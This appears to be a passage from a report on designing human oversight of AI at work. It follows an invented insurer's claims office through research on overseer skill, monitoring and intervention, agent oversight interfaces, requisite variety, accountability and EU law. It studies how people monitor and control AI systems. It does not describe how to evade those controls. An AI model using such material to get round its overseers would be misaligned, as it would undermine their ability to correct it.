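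Faas and colleagues combined these findings with SMART, a recent model of work design whose letters stand for stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable work, to produce 12 points for designers to consider. They don't present the points as rules because some can conflict. For example, reminding overseers of the people affected by their decisions can make the work more meaningful, but also harder to bear if the overseers don't have time to do it properly.

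Some participants wanted overseers to ask the AI system to grade an answer again instead of correcting the grade themselves. That makes the role clearer, but it also conflicts with the knowledge criterion, because overseers who never grade will gradually get worse at recognising a bad grade. Participants also found it more meaningful to help students than to take points away. If overseers follow that preference, they will leave errors in students' favour uncorrected, much as an office that relies on appeals will miss its overpayments.

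The workshops show how 12 people aged 20 to 32 experienced 20 minutes of oversight. Faas and colleagues analysed what the participants said and built, but did not test whether the new interfaces would help anyone find more errors. Such a short session also cannot show which features would still motivate people after a year.

### Rotation, unaided work and learning tasks

Job rotation is the most familiar way to break up a day of checking. The Durham miners who rotated freely coped better with strain than those who stuck to one job. In the claims office, a handler could change places with an appeals officer for a month. The handler would see which errors reach customers, and the appeals officer would see the drafts those errors came from. The swap wouldn't need extra staff, but both people would need training and would be slow at first. Frequent rotation can also keep people from becoming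 expert at difficult work, so the insurer might exempt the one person who understands fraud by repair firms. None of the studies above measured whether rotation helps people catch AI errors.

After the Polish study, experts called for regular work without AI to counter fading skill, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The doctors in the study were already doing this. They carried out 648 unaided examinations in those three months, about 34 each, and still found fewer adenomas. If AI did cause the drop, practice alone was not enough to prevent it. Unaided work probably also needs feedback, so that people notice when they have begun to miss things.

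An office that reviews every draft could do this without much extra time. Suppose each handler decides 3 claims a day with the draft hidden, then compares the two results. At 12 minutes each, the office's 36 hidden-draft claims take 432 minutes, about 9% of its working time. The other 564 drafts would still get 7.5 minutes each instead of 7.8. Where handler and draft disagree, a colleague has to decide who was right, which takes more time, but both the handler and the insurer can learn from the answer. Handlers who already judge every claim before seeing the draft don't need separate practice, but managers should watch for people who rush that judgement because they know a check will follow.

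The insurer could also adapt the feedback that worked for Maier and colleagues by showing each handler how often they opened the original documents before approving a draft. This costs little, but handlers may start opening documents just to improve the figure, especially if their manager also sees it.

Trainees need tasks that the office keeps away from the AI system. If small payments go out automatically, the insurer could set aside 20 of those 400 claims a day for trainees to decide without help, and an experienced handler could discuss each one with them afterwards. If each claim takes the trainee 15 minutes and the experienced handler 5, this uses 400 minutes a day, almost a quarter of the 1,680 minutes left over in that arrangement. Some customers will also wait longer for a payment that the system could have made in seconds. Later in their training, the trainees should be able to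 use AI, preferably to explain policy terms or challenge a decision they have already reached. The insurer pays for this training now and benefits only when its experienced handlers leave, so a manager with an annual budget will be tempted to cut it first.

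## Giving overseers the information and power to intervene

Overseers need both the information to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. A handler who has kept their skill can still let a wrong refusal go out if the screen doesn't show the invoice or if the only button is "approve".

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They name four conditions:

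- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would help.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any of the available actions and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risks, while giving due weight to other people's interests.

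An arrangement can meet three of these four conditions and still fail. Overseers lack causal power if the stop button doesn't work, or if they reject a draft refusal and the system drafts the same letter again. They lack epistemic access if they may reject anything but see only a summary. Sterz and colleagues' example of a problem with self-control is a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. Their example for intentions is a racist overseer who overrides a university admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. A more ordinary case is a personnel manager who has to invite the best candidates and also correct the system's unfairness. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

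These conditions come from argument, not experiments. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "enough" imprecise because what an overseer needs depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications, a person might only need to be able to disregard its advice and report problems to the supplier. The list is still useful for diagnosing failures of oversight, since responding to every missed error with more training will not help a handler whose corrections have no effect.

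### How much an overseer has to understand

Overseers can have epistemic access without knowing how a model works. Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer can be unsure or even ignorant about some things, as long as they know enough to reduce the risk. In the roof claim, the overseer needs to know that the roofer dated the invoice a week after the storm, that approving the draft sends a refusal, and that correcting the date restarts the cover check. An engineer who knew everything about the model but couldn't open the invoice would be less able to help this customer.

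It helps handlers to know how the system tends to go wrong, for instance that it confuses the date of an invoice with the date of the damage. They can learn this from examples, and Sterz and colleagues recommend training that shows people the system's errors before they start overseeing it. People who repair the model also need technical knowledge.

Some outputs give the overseer nothing to check. If a system assigns a claim a high fraud score without giving reasons, the office has to find independent evidence or accept that nobody is really overseeing that score.

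### Five questions about one wrong draft

Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions and divide the overseer's work into smaller steps. Monitoring succeeds if the relevant information is available and the person notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention succeeds if the person can act and the action is feasible in the circumstances. In the invented roof claim, where the AI system mistook the date of the roofer's invoice for the date of the damage and drafted a wrong refusal, oversight can fail at each of these steps.

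1. Is the information available? The invoice is in another program, and nothing in the summary on the screen suggests a mistake. Information can also arrive too late, or lie scattered across several systems.
2. Does the handler notice it? Suppose the office adds the customer's own date to the screen. It now stands in small type among 30 other fields, and this is the handler's fortieth draft of the day.
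3. Does the handler interpret it correctly? They may see that the dates differ and conclude that the customer made a typing error, because the system is usually right. A clear rule about which document counts would help, and so would feedback on earlier cases.
4. Is the handler able to act? This takes permission, skill and willingness. Perhaps only a supervisor may change a date, or every correction slows the handler down and counts against a daily target. Where several people share the work, each may also assume that a colleague has reported the fault.
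5. Is the action feasible in time? The supervisor is back tomorrow, but the letters go out at five o'clock.

A correct letter requires a yes to all five questions. If each step went right in 93% of cases, independently of the others, handlers would stop about 70% of wrong drafts (0.93⁵), the same rate as in the invented office. Making one step perfect would raise this only to about 75%. In practice, one step is probably much weaker than the rest, and the insurer should find out which before it spends money. If handlers lack the necessary information for 30% of the wrong drafts, they can't stop more than 70%, however attentive they are.

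### Observing, predicting and directing an AI agent

A person can inspect a draft decision before it has any effect, but an AI agent carries out a task in several steps, for instance by operating a web browser, and some of those steps may be irreversible by the time anyone sees the result. Designers of such systems can draw on work with robots. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) sets out three requirements for people and machines that depend on each other in a shared task, and all three apply to both the people and the machines.

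Observability means each party shows the other the relevant parts of its status and its knowledge of the task, and can interpret what the other shows. Predictability means each acts consistently enough for the other to rely on it when planning. Directability means each can influence what the other does, by a command or more gently by a suggestion or warning. Johnson and colleagues cite an earlier field study in which scientists worked with a robot in a desert. The scientists couldn't watch it carry out their commands, were puzzled by some of its decisions, and couldn't step in where only the robot could act.

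*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes features of Magentic-UI, a research interface for an agent that uses a browser. These features meet each requirement from the person's side. The right-hand column below adds invented examples from the agent's side, for an agent that collects missing documents for the claims office.

| | What the person can do | What the agent can do |
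|---|---|---|
| Observability | Watch the browser live, or open the screenshot that belongs to an action | Register that a handler has already phoned the customer |
| Predictability | Read the plan before the agent starts | Rely on a rule that handlers answer its questions by noon |
| Directability | Edit the plan, take over the browser, or refuse an irreversible action such as a payment | Ask the handler which of two policies applies, and wait for the answer |

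Johnson and colleagues want designers to give overseers as much information and power to intervene as the shared task needs and no more, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

### What explanations, confidence scores and alerts achieve

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether people find an agent's errors when they can see a record of its steps. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, person and agent together got a pizza order wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, a list of tuna recipes in 5 of 10, and a price comparison for aquarium passes in 10 of 12. Participants found the record long and repetitive. In the failed pizza order, the record listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained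 only two. For the recipes, the agent usually failed because it never scrolled down to the relevant part of the page, an omission that is hard to notice in a record of the steps it did take.

The second study gave another 12 people finished answers with one of three kinds of summary. They found the most errors with a specification, fewer with citations, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 more people. These people found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is concerning.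 People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had been reasonable. An explanation can convince overseers that an answer is plausible without helping them judge whether it is true.

Experts spot large planted errors more often than small ones, but they still miss many of the large ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts objected to 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They rarely revised their own ratings, which may mean that noticing an error doesn't lead to action, or may mean that their own ratings were already sound.

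One way organisations use confidence scores is to decide which cases go to people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a set-up in which the AI system's rating stands if its confidence is above a threshold, and people rate everything else. This is sensible if the system is more accurate when it is more confident, but it also matters what those people see. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got only 46 of them right. When people saw its two most likely answers, they did much better on those 46 questions but not meaningfully better on the other 76. On those 76, people who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. An insurer that sends a claim to a handler because the system is unsure should therefore probably leave out the system's draft decision.

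The other use is to show the score to overseers so that they know when to trust the system. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to detect deception with the help of a model whose accuracy and confidence they could see. The better of two models was right 90% of the time by itself, but people who used it were right 76% of the time because they overturned many of its correct judgements. People are generally poor at detecting lies, so perhaps no display would have made their oversight useful. A radiologist or an experienced handler has more skill at their task. Still, people accepted too many of the AI's judgements in one experiment and rejected too many in the other, so showing a score is not enough to produce the right amount of trust.

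None of these experiments tested alerts. Gaube and colleagues list alerts as one way to help people notice a problem, but noticing is only one of the five steps. The date comparison in the claims office draws attention to a mismatch, but the handler still has to work out which date is right. Alerts also cover only problems that somebody anticipated, and handlers may come to treat the absence of an alert as proof that a draft is sound.

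For the insurer, showing the two dates side by side is still probably more useful than explaining the system's reasoning, because the handler can check the dates instead of having to trust the explanation. The dates won't reveal a document the system never opened, so the screen should also list the pages the system did not use.

### Choosing between interventions

An overseer who finds an error can respond in several ways, some of which take far more resources than others. The table shows how each would work in the invented office.

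| Intervention | When it fits | What it costs or leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one output | A single misread date | The cause remains, so the error may return tomorrow |
| Pause the system | Many drafts look wrong and nobody knows how many | Claims wait until someone restarts the system or takes over the work |
| Narrow its permitted uses | The errors are confined to one kind of claim | Somebody has to define that kind, and people have to handle it |
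| Escalate | The handler can't judge the problem or can't fix it | Nothing improves until the other person responds |
| Return the task to people | The system is unsuitable, or will be unavailable for a long time | The office needs enough people who can still do the work |

One fault may call for several kinds of intervention. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist changes a wrong report, a committee restricts the AI tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and informs the supplier.

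Overseers may hardly ever dare to pause the whole system, even if that seems the safest power to give them. If an unaided decision takes 12 minutes, the 12 handlers can decide 390 claims a day, and the backlog grows by 210 every day that the system is off. Suppose instead that only refusals that depend on a date are unreliable, and overseers can switch off the AI for just those. If there are 40 a day, handling them without AI takes 480 minutes, about a tenth of the office's time, and leaves 7.5 minutes for each of the other drafts. A handler or supervisor would need far less courage to restrict the system in this way. The supplier has to make this technically possible, so the insurer should ask for it in the contract.

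### Why a single approve button covers so little

The law of requisite variety, which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby explained in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), is a general reason to give overseers more than one response. "Variety" means the number of different states something can be in. In one of the book's examples, a press photographer has to take pictures of 20 subjects that differ in distance and brightness. The camera needs at least 20 settings if all the negatives are to come out equally sharp and dense.

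Ashby derives the law from a game. A disturbance occurs, a regulator chooses a response, and a table gives the outcome for each combination. He assumes that the same response to two different disturbances always gives two different outcomes. To keep the outcome constant, the regulator must then change its response with every new disturbance. Once it has used all its responses, it has to repeat one, and a new outcome appears. It follows that

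number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

A regulator that has three responses to nine disturbances can't reduce the number of different outcomes below three, however well it chooses. If it has only one response, there are at least nine outcomes, so it makes no difference.

In the claims office, the disturbances are the errors a draft can contain. The system may misread a date, apply old policy terms to every claim after an update, misjudge a kind of storm damage it has not processed before, or fail to detect that a repair firm is padding its invoices. If handlers have only an "approve" button, they have two responses to all four faults: they can press it and let the error reach the customer or the insurer's accounts, or not press it and leave the claim unsettled. They need to be able to correct the misread date, pause processing and tell the supplier about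 the old policy terms, have a person decide the claim for unfamiliar damage, and get the padded invoices investigated.

Ashby's assumption is often too strict for an office. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that the popular version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances, doesn't hold in general. A bacterium can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet this is normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in a complicated environment. Some office responses are similarly broad. Giving a claim to an experienced person deals with a misread date, unfamiliar damage and probably several faults nobody has listed. The insurer therefore needs at least one broad response for the unexpected and a few cheaper, more specific ones for the faults it sees every week, rather than a separate button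 for every fault.

Overseers may not use every option they have. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that only what a system will actually do in operation, not everything it can do, counts towards requisite variety. A handler who has five buttons but must process 50 claims a day may in practice use only one. Overseers also need to act in time. Chin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year, which is useless however powerful the heating is. A committee that meets monthly to decide whether to pause the AI system is also too slow, because the office sends about 600 decisions every working day.

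Ashby adds that a regulator's control is limited by the information it receives. If all four faults produce the same summary on the handler's screen, extra buttons won't help, because the handler can't tell which one to press.

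## Matching accountability to control

Even handlers with good information and several ways to respond will let some wrong decisions through, and the insurer has to decide who is accountable for them. In the hypothetical roof claim, the supplier built the tool that misread the date on the invoice, a manager decided how many drafts a handler must clear in a day, and the handler approved the refusal. When the customer complains, the handler is the easiest person to blame because neither the supplier nor the manager approved the letter.

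### Control enables and accountability motivates

Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026) argue in *Taming artificial intelligence* that control enables people to prevent harm from AI and accountability motivates them to do so. Risk therefore rises when someone has one without the other.

Control here means the ability to understand, predict and influence a situation, as it does for Hollnagel and Woods. Accountability, as Mark Bovens defines it, is a relationship between a person and a "forum", which may be an employer, colleagues, a regulator, a court or the public. The person has to explain and justify their conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. One person can face several forums with different standards. A claims handler may have to explain to a supervisor why they cleared only 40 drafts, and to an appeals officer why they did not read a file.

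Someone who is accountable for an error but has no control over it cannot prevent it, and someone who has control but no accountability may lose nothing by letting it happen. Both problems often arise because a party with control can pass accountability to a party without it. For instance, the invented supplier might require users in its contract to verify every output. The insurer might then have handlers tick a box to confirm that they have read the whole file, although it gives them 7.8 minutes per claim. Neither measure makes it easier to find a wrong date, even though both look like safeguards.

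Grote and colleagues support this with earlier findings. Hall and colleagues found in 2006 that accountability caused less strain in people who had more autonomy at work. A 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability reduces decision-making biases only if people understand those biases and their effects. If that holds for automation bias, telling handlers they are accountable for missed errors won't help much unless they also understand why they miss them.

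These findings concern stress and judgement in general, not harm from AI. The factory studies by Wall and colleagues are more relevant because downtime fell when operators gained control over faults, but the studies did not vary how much the operators had to answer for. Grote and colleagues set out six propositions, illustrate them with cases, and leave the testing to future research. A convincing test would have to vary control and accountability separately. For example, it could give some teams the power to correct dates, make others explain the errors they missed, and do both with the rest. For now, the theory is a plausible way to look for problems, but nobody has measured how much an organisation gains by fixing them.

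### How control moves away from the user

People have less control over AI systems that act more independently and learn from new data while in use. Grote and colleagues call this combination "autonomous adaptivity" and describe three levels of it.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical system | Programmed rules, or a trained model with few parameters | A trained model with many parameters that no longer changes | A deep neural network that keeps learning from new data |
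| Users' control over outcomes | Full, if the system is explainable and they make the final decision | Partial at best | None: they rely on the system |
| Developers' control | Over how the system works | Over how it works, and partly over outcomes, by limiting its use | Partial, through intense testing and monitoring |
| Who answers for outcomes | Users | Developers | Developers |
| Who answers for how the system works | Developers | Developers | Developers, or their senior managers if the developers cannot establish control |

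Each of these assignments holds only if people have been given the means to control what they answer for. At the low level, users need time to add their own information, and managers must not punish them for overruling the system. At the medium level, developers can "freeze" a system once it is accurate enough, so that it stops changing and users can learn how it behaves. At the high level, even developers can't fully understand or predict the system. If senior managers push them to release it without adequate testing, the managers should answer for the result. Grote and colleagues expect this accountability to make managers more willing to pay for sound risk procedures and to work with independent oversight bodies.

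Although people should answer only for what they control, developers answer for systems that they control only in part. This is justified because developers can increase their control by running more tests or restricting what the system does. A claims handler who has to answer for the same outcomes has no such options. When assigning accountability, it therefore helps to consider who could gain control with reasonable effort, as well as who has it now.

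A system's level is still too crude to determine who should answer for a particular letter. The insurer's system probably stays the same between updates, which puts it at the medium level, so its developers would answer for outcomes. But a handler who sees the invoice next to the draft has more control over that refusal than a developer who never sees the claim. And even a simple price formula leaves handlers without control if they can't see the figures it uses. The insurer would do better to assign accountability for each decision separately, based on who controls it.

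Grote and colleagues also want the users' managers to prevent misuse of the little control that users still have at the medium level. This advice could backfire if a manager already thinks that handlers reject too many drafts. The manager could treat every rejection as misuse, and handlers would soon stop rejecting drafts.

### Operating envelopes

Developers can regain some control over a system they do not fully understand by giving it an operating envelope, a set of limits that keeps it to conditions it has been shown to handle. Grote and colleagues take the idea from a 2021 paper by Asatiani and colleagues. For example, if developers trained a face recognition system only on well-lit photographs, they might let it decide only about well-lit photographs. An envelope can also rule out certain outputs, such as speeding by a self-driving car. Developers can set both kinds of limit without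 knowing how the system reaches its results.

For the invented claims office, the envelope might include only claims with legible documents and kinds of damage that were common in the trial. It might also bar the system from drafting a refusal when the date it has read differs from the customer's date. Suppose these rules send 100 of the 600 daily claims to people, and that the system would have produced 14 of its 24 wrong drafts on those 100. At 12 minutes each, these claims take 1,200 minutes, about a quarter of the handlers' time, leaving 7 minutes instead of 7.8 for each of the other drafts.

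This is worthwhile only if people make fewer mistakes when they decide those 100 claims by themselves than when they review drafts. Reviewing drafts, they would have missed about 4 of the 14 wrong drafts and wrongly changed about 4 of the 86 sound ones, a total of about 8 mistakes. The insurer should check that people make fewer mistakes than this on their own before it draws the boundary.

An envelope also makes it easier to say who is accountable for what. The supplier can be held accountable for how the system performs inside the limits, and a manager for admitting a new kind of claim without evidence. However, someone has to recognise when a case lies outside the limits, and damage from an unfamiliar kind of storm may look ordinary in the documents. The limits also depend on tests of a particular model, so they may not hold after an update.

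Sometimes it is better to choose a simpler system from the start. Grote and colleagues describe a project in which researchers and a public health agency built a tool for tracing the contacts of people with Covid-19. After long consultation, they chose a slightly less accurate but far simpler model that everyone involved could understand, so that the people who had to answer for the tool could follow what it did.

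### Shared governance and unequal power

An AI tool often depends on several organisations. One supplies data, another supplies the underlying model, a third builds the product and a fourth uses it, so no single party controls the whole. Grote and colleagues therefore recommend decentralised governance, in which the parties agree on the rules, monitor each other and share control and accountability. Under centralised governance, the managers of one firm set the rules and deal with each of the others separately. The argument for sharing is that developers and users know the technology and the work best, and that fixed rules from one firm become outdated as the system changes through use.

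The parties then have to negotiate. If they treat control and accountability as fixed quantities to divide, each will try to get as much control and as little accountability as possible. Grote and colleagues hope instead for "integrative" negotiation, in which the parties look for arrangements that benefit all of them. They expect this to be more likely if the parties share a lot of information, try to see each other's point of view, and accept that all of them are accountable for reducing risk.

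In one example, a company was developing an AI hiring tool, and its data scientists needed performance ratings that managers and employees were reluctant to hand over. The personnel department mediated, explained the legal and ethical limits to the data scientists, and introduced a common standard for performance ratings across the company. The case shows that people negotiate over control in this way, but it doesn't show that the hiring tool did less harm as a result.

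The claims office has similar opportunities. If the supplier displays the passage that each date came from, handlers find more errors, the insurer pays for fewer appeals and the supplier gets fewer complaints. Cooperation can reduce future harm for everyone, but someone still has to pay for the errors that remain, and the insurer must pay any compensation that the supplier avoids.

Unequal power is a bigger problem for the theory. Grote and colleagues acknowledge abundant evidence that powerful parties tend to do better in negotiations at the expense of weaker ones. Their examples include Tesla, which by their account frustrated a US regulator's attempts to learn how its Autopilot system worked, and Uber, which refused to disclose the algorithms it uses to match drivers with customers and evaluate drivers. They hope that powerful parties will give up some control once they see that cooperation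 works better for everyone, or once accountability has become a shared norm, but the Tesla and Uber examples illustrate the problem more than they support this hope.

Matching accountability to control is hard when a vendor, an employer and its staff have unequal bargaining power. An insurer with 12 claims handlers is a small customer, so a large vendor can offer it a standard contract and wait for it to sign. The handlers depend on the insurer for their jobs and may keep quiet about problems with a tool that their managers have praised. The people whose claims the system decides aren't part of the negotiation, and Grote and colleagues say they consider these people's interests only indirectly. Goodwill will probably not be enough, so the weaker parties need something to bargain with, such as a works council's right to delay a system, a joint purchase by several insurers, or a legal duty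 that the vendor has to meet anyway.

Developers can sometimes help workers through the way they design a tool. In a study by Myers that Grote and colleagues cite, developers designed a tool for reporting operational problems so that workers could also use it to raise issues of their own, even against their managers' interests. This depended on the goodwill of individual developers, though, and a later version of the tool could easily remove that option.

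Sharing accountability can also weaken it. If the supplier, the insurer and the handlers are jointly accountable for every letter, each can blame the other two. Grote and colleagues want people to share responsibility rather than just spread it around, but their theory doesn't include a way to tell the difference in advance. A practical safeguard is to discuss decisions together but make one person accountable for each.

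### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where blame lands on the person nearest to a failure. Johann Laux, who studies the law of human oversight, explained the term in an Oxford Internet Institute podcast by comparing it to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

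Laux's example is the two Boeing 737 Max crashes. People first blamed the pilots, but it later became clear that an automated system had kept pushing the nose of the plane down. According to Grote and colleagues, the pilots could not override the flawed software. The pilots had formal command of the aircraft, but Boeing had designed the system that took control from them.

After an air crash, investigators can examine the design and correct a first impression that the operator was at fault. A wrong refusal letter brings no such investigation, so in an office that impression may well go uncorrected. A supervisor talks to the handler named in the file, and nobody examines the screen the handler was using.

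The person nearest the error can still be at fault. A handler who saw two conflicting dates side by side and approved the refusal anyway should have to explain why. An office can decide whether to hold a handler accountable by asking whether they could have understood the error, expected it and changed the outcome. Disciplining handlers for errors that never appeared on their screens would make the office less safe, because managers would think they had dealt with the problem.

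### Whether oversight rules excuse flawed systems

In 2022 the legal and policy scholar Ben Green objected more broadly to rules that require a person to oversee an algorithm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he argued that these rules assume people can do this well, when the evidence suggests they mostly cannot. He also argued that the rules make a flawed system look acceptable, because a person is supposedly watching it, and let the agency and its vendor shift responsibility to front-line staff. Green wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

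Laux mentions research showing that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is involved. That trust is misplaced if the human is not effective. The invented insurer could truthfully advertise that a person checks every decision, even though, on the figures used so far, the checks would raise the number of wrong decisions from 24 to 36 a day.

One reply is that having no oversight can be disastrous. In *Accountable AI*, Constantino (2025) gives the example of Robodebt, an automated system that the Australian government introduced in 2016. It compared welfare payments with annual tax records and generated debts for supposed overpayments, which recipients then had to disprove. A federal court ruled it unlawful in November 2019. Constantino believes that proper human oversight might have prevented its worst consequences, some of which endangered lives.

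Robodebt supports this reply only in part. Its method of calculation was wrong, because annual income doesn't show what someone earned in the weeks they received a benefit. To prevent the errors, a caseworker who approved debts one at a time would have had to reject the method itself, and the government could have pointed to the caseworker's signature. Oversight would have helped if it had included the power to stop the whole programme. Constantino's other public-sector case, a Dutch system called SyRI that gave people risk scores for welfare fraud, fits Green's argument better. A court found it unlawful partly because it violated privacy and the government would not reveal how it worked, problems that checking individual scores could not have fixed.

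Another reply is that organisations can design oversight better and then test it, as Gaube and colleagues propose. Laux contrasts this with a checklist approach, in which an employer gives the overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors and ticks off "instructed". Finding out whether the instructions work would mean testing the overseer afterwards, which is slower and more expensive. Laux would like researchers to evaluate every such policy before anyone relies on it, which comes close to Green's own demand for evidence. Laux has also argued elsewhere for institutions that build in distrust of the overseers too. The remaining dispute is mainly about what to do while there is no evidence, when Green would not let the agency use the system.

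A third reply is that a human decision-maker has value even if they don't catch more errors. Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture argued in the same podcast that people expect somebody to be accountable for decisions about them, such as whether they get a loan. This is convincing if that person can explain the decision and change it. Otherwise, the applicant has someone to complain to, but that person is in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a decision they couldn't control.

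Green was writing about governments, whose clients usually can't go elsewhere. A policyholder can change insurers, but not for a roof that is already damaged, so the objection applies to the claims office too. It suggests that review by a handler should never be the insurer's reason for using a system it would otherwise consider too unreliable.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems between providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use it in their work. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

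Article 26 addresses the deployer, which at work is usually the employer. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them. Constantino argues that the two articles make sense only together. Staff can override a system only if the provider has built an override function and the employer allows them to use it.

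Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, left their wording alone but postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which should have applied from August 2026. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which include employment, education and credit assessment.
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of products such as medical devices.

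A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An employer that buys a tool in 2027 could use it for years without these duties. People will probably disagree about whether a new version of the underlying model counts as a significant change.

The amendment also weakened the "AI literacy" duty, which covers AI systems of every risk level. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

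The invented insurer may not have a high-risk system. In insurance, the Act's high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not claims for storm damage. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, nevertheless mentions routing insurance claims as a use for which a company needs a written, approved explanation of its classification. The insurer could also have a high-risk system if it used AI to monitor and evaluate its handlers, for example by scoring how often each one overrules a draft, because that use would fall under the list's employment category.

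A separate European Union law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organize work through an app, such as delivery and ride-hailing platforms. Article 10 requires a platform to have "sufficient human resources" to oversee the effects of its automated decisions. Overseers need competence, training and the authority to override a decision, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate these effects with workers' representatives. If it finds that the decisions have violated someone's rights, it must act to prevent further violations, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it. Only a human may suspend or close a worker's account.

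Under Article 11, workers can also demand an explanation and a review, and the platform must answer a review request within two weeks. This gives them what Bovens calls a forum, to which the platform must justify itself.

Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Hungary had taken no steps to do so when the law firm CMS wrote *From gig to guarantee*. In *EU Platform Work Directive*, the lawyers Parekh and Bell say it is uncertain how member states will implement the rules. *A window of opportunity at risk*, published in Internet Policy Review, reports that the debate in Germany has increasingly narrowed to questions of legal classification. If other countries do the same, they may copy the oversight rules into national law without much thought about how to enforce them.

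The two laws contain some of the requirements that sociotechnical research would lead one to expect, and leave out others.

| What overseers need | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Platform Work Directive, Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence and training | Required | Required |
| Authority to intervene | Required | Required |
| Information about how the system behaves | Required | Not specified |
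| Support | Required, but undefined | Not mentioned |
| Enough staff | Not mentioned | Required |
| Protection from dismissal for overseeing | Not mentioned | Required |
| Enough time for each case | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| A job that maintains skill and attention | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

An employer could argue that the AI Act lets it set workloads, because Article 26 explicitly preserves its freedom to organise its own resources and activities. A regulator could reply that a handler with seven minutes to review a 40-page file lacks the "necessary support" the Act requires. The European Commission is to issue guidelines on both articles, which could settle the question. Until then, an office that gives each handler a course and an override button probably has a good case that it complies, even if it also assigns each of them 50 drafts a day.

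The IAPP reports that when company teams are asked for evidence of human oversight, they often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart shows who is accountable to whom, but not whether those people can understand or change what the system does.

### Who answers for what in the claims office

The insurer can find its own mismatches by listing its decisions and asking who can understand, predict and influence each one, and who currently answers for it. The table does this for the system as first planned, in which handlers review drafts. It also covers automatic payment of small claims, which the insurer is considering. The "head of claims" manages the office.

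| Decision | Who can understand it | Who can predict it | Who can influence it | Who answers now | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a claim because of a date | Nobody, until an appeals officer reads the invoice | The supplier, if it tracks such errors | Handler, by rejecting the draft | Handler | Show both dates and their sources. Until then, the head of claims answers |
| Pay a small claim automatically | Nobody sees the single claim | Head of claims, from sample checks | Head of claims, through the payment limit | Nobody | Name the head of claims, and check samples |
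| Value unusual damage | Experienced handler | Experienced handler, in part | Handler, by ordering an inspection | Handler | None, if the handler has time for it |
| Update the AI model | Supplier | Supplier, in part | Supplier | Insurer, to its customers | Require notice, a test on old claims and a right to return to the old version |
| Set the number of drafts per day | Head of claims and handlers | Head of claims and handlers | Head of claims | Handlers, through the errors they miss | Head of claims answers for errors caused by the pace |

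Changing the screen is probably the best place to start, because it gives handlers control over date refusals and makes it fair to ask them about the ones they miss. The mismatch over the model update is harder to fix because the insurer needs the supplier's agreement. If the supplier refuses, the insurer can still gain some influence, at its own expense, by running a few hundred old claims through each new version and no longer using the system if the results get worse.

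Answering for a decision can mean giving an understandable account of one's actions, having a duty to perform a task, or being liable under law or contract, a distinction from earlier work that Grote and colleagues refer to. For an automatic payment, the head of claims would have the duty to set and check the limit, and the insurer would bear the loss. For a date refusal, the handler would explain what they checked, and the insurer would compensate the customer. A handler can therefore be accountable for their own part in a decision without bearing the consequences of everyone else's part.

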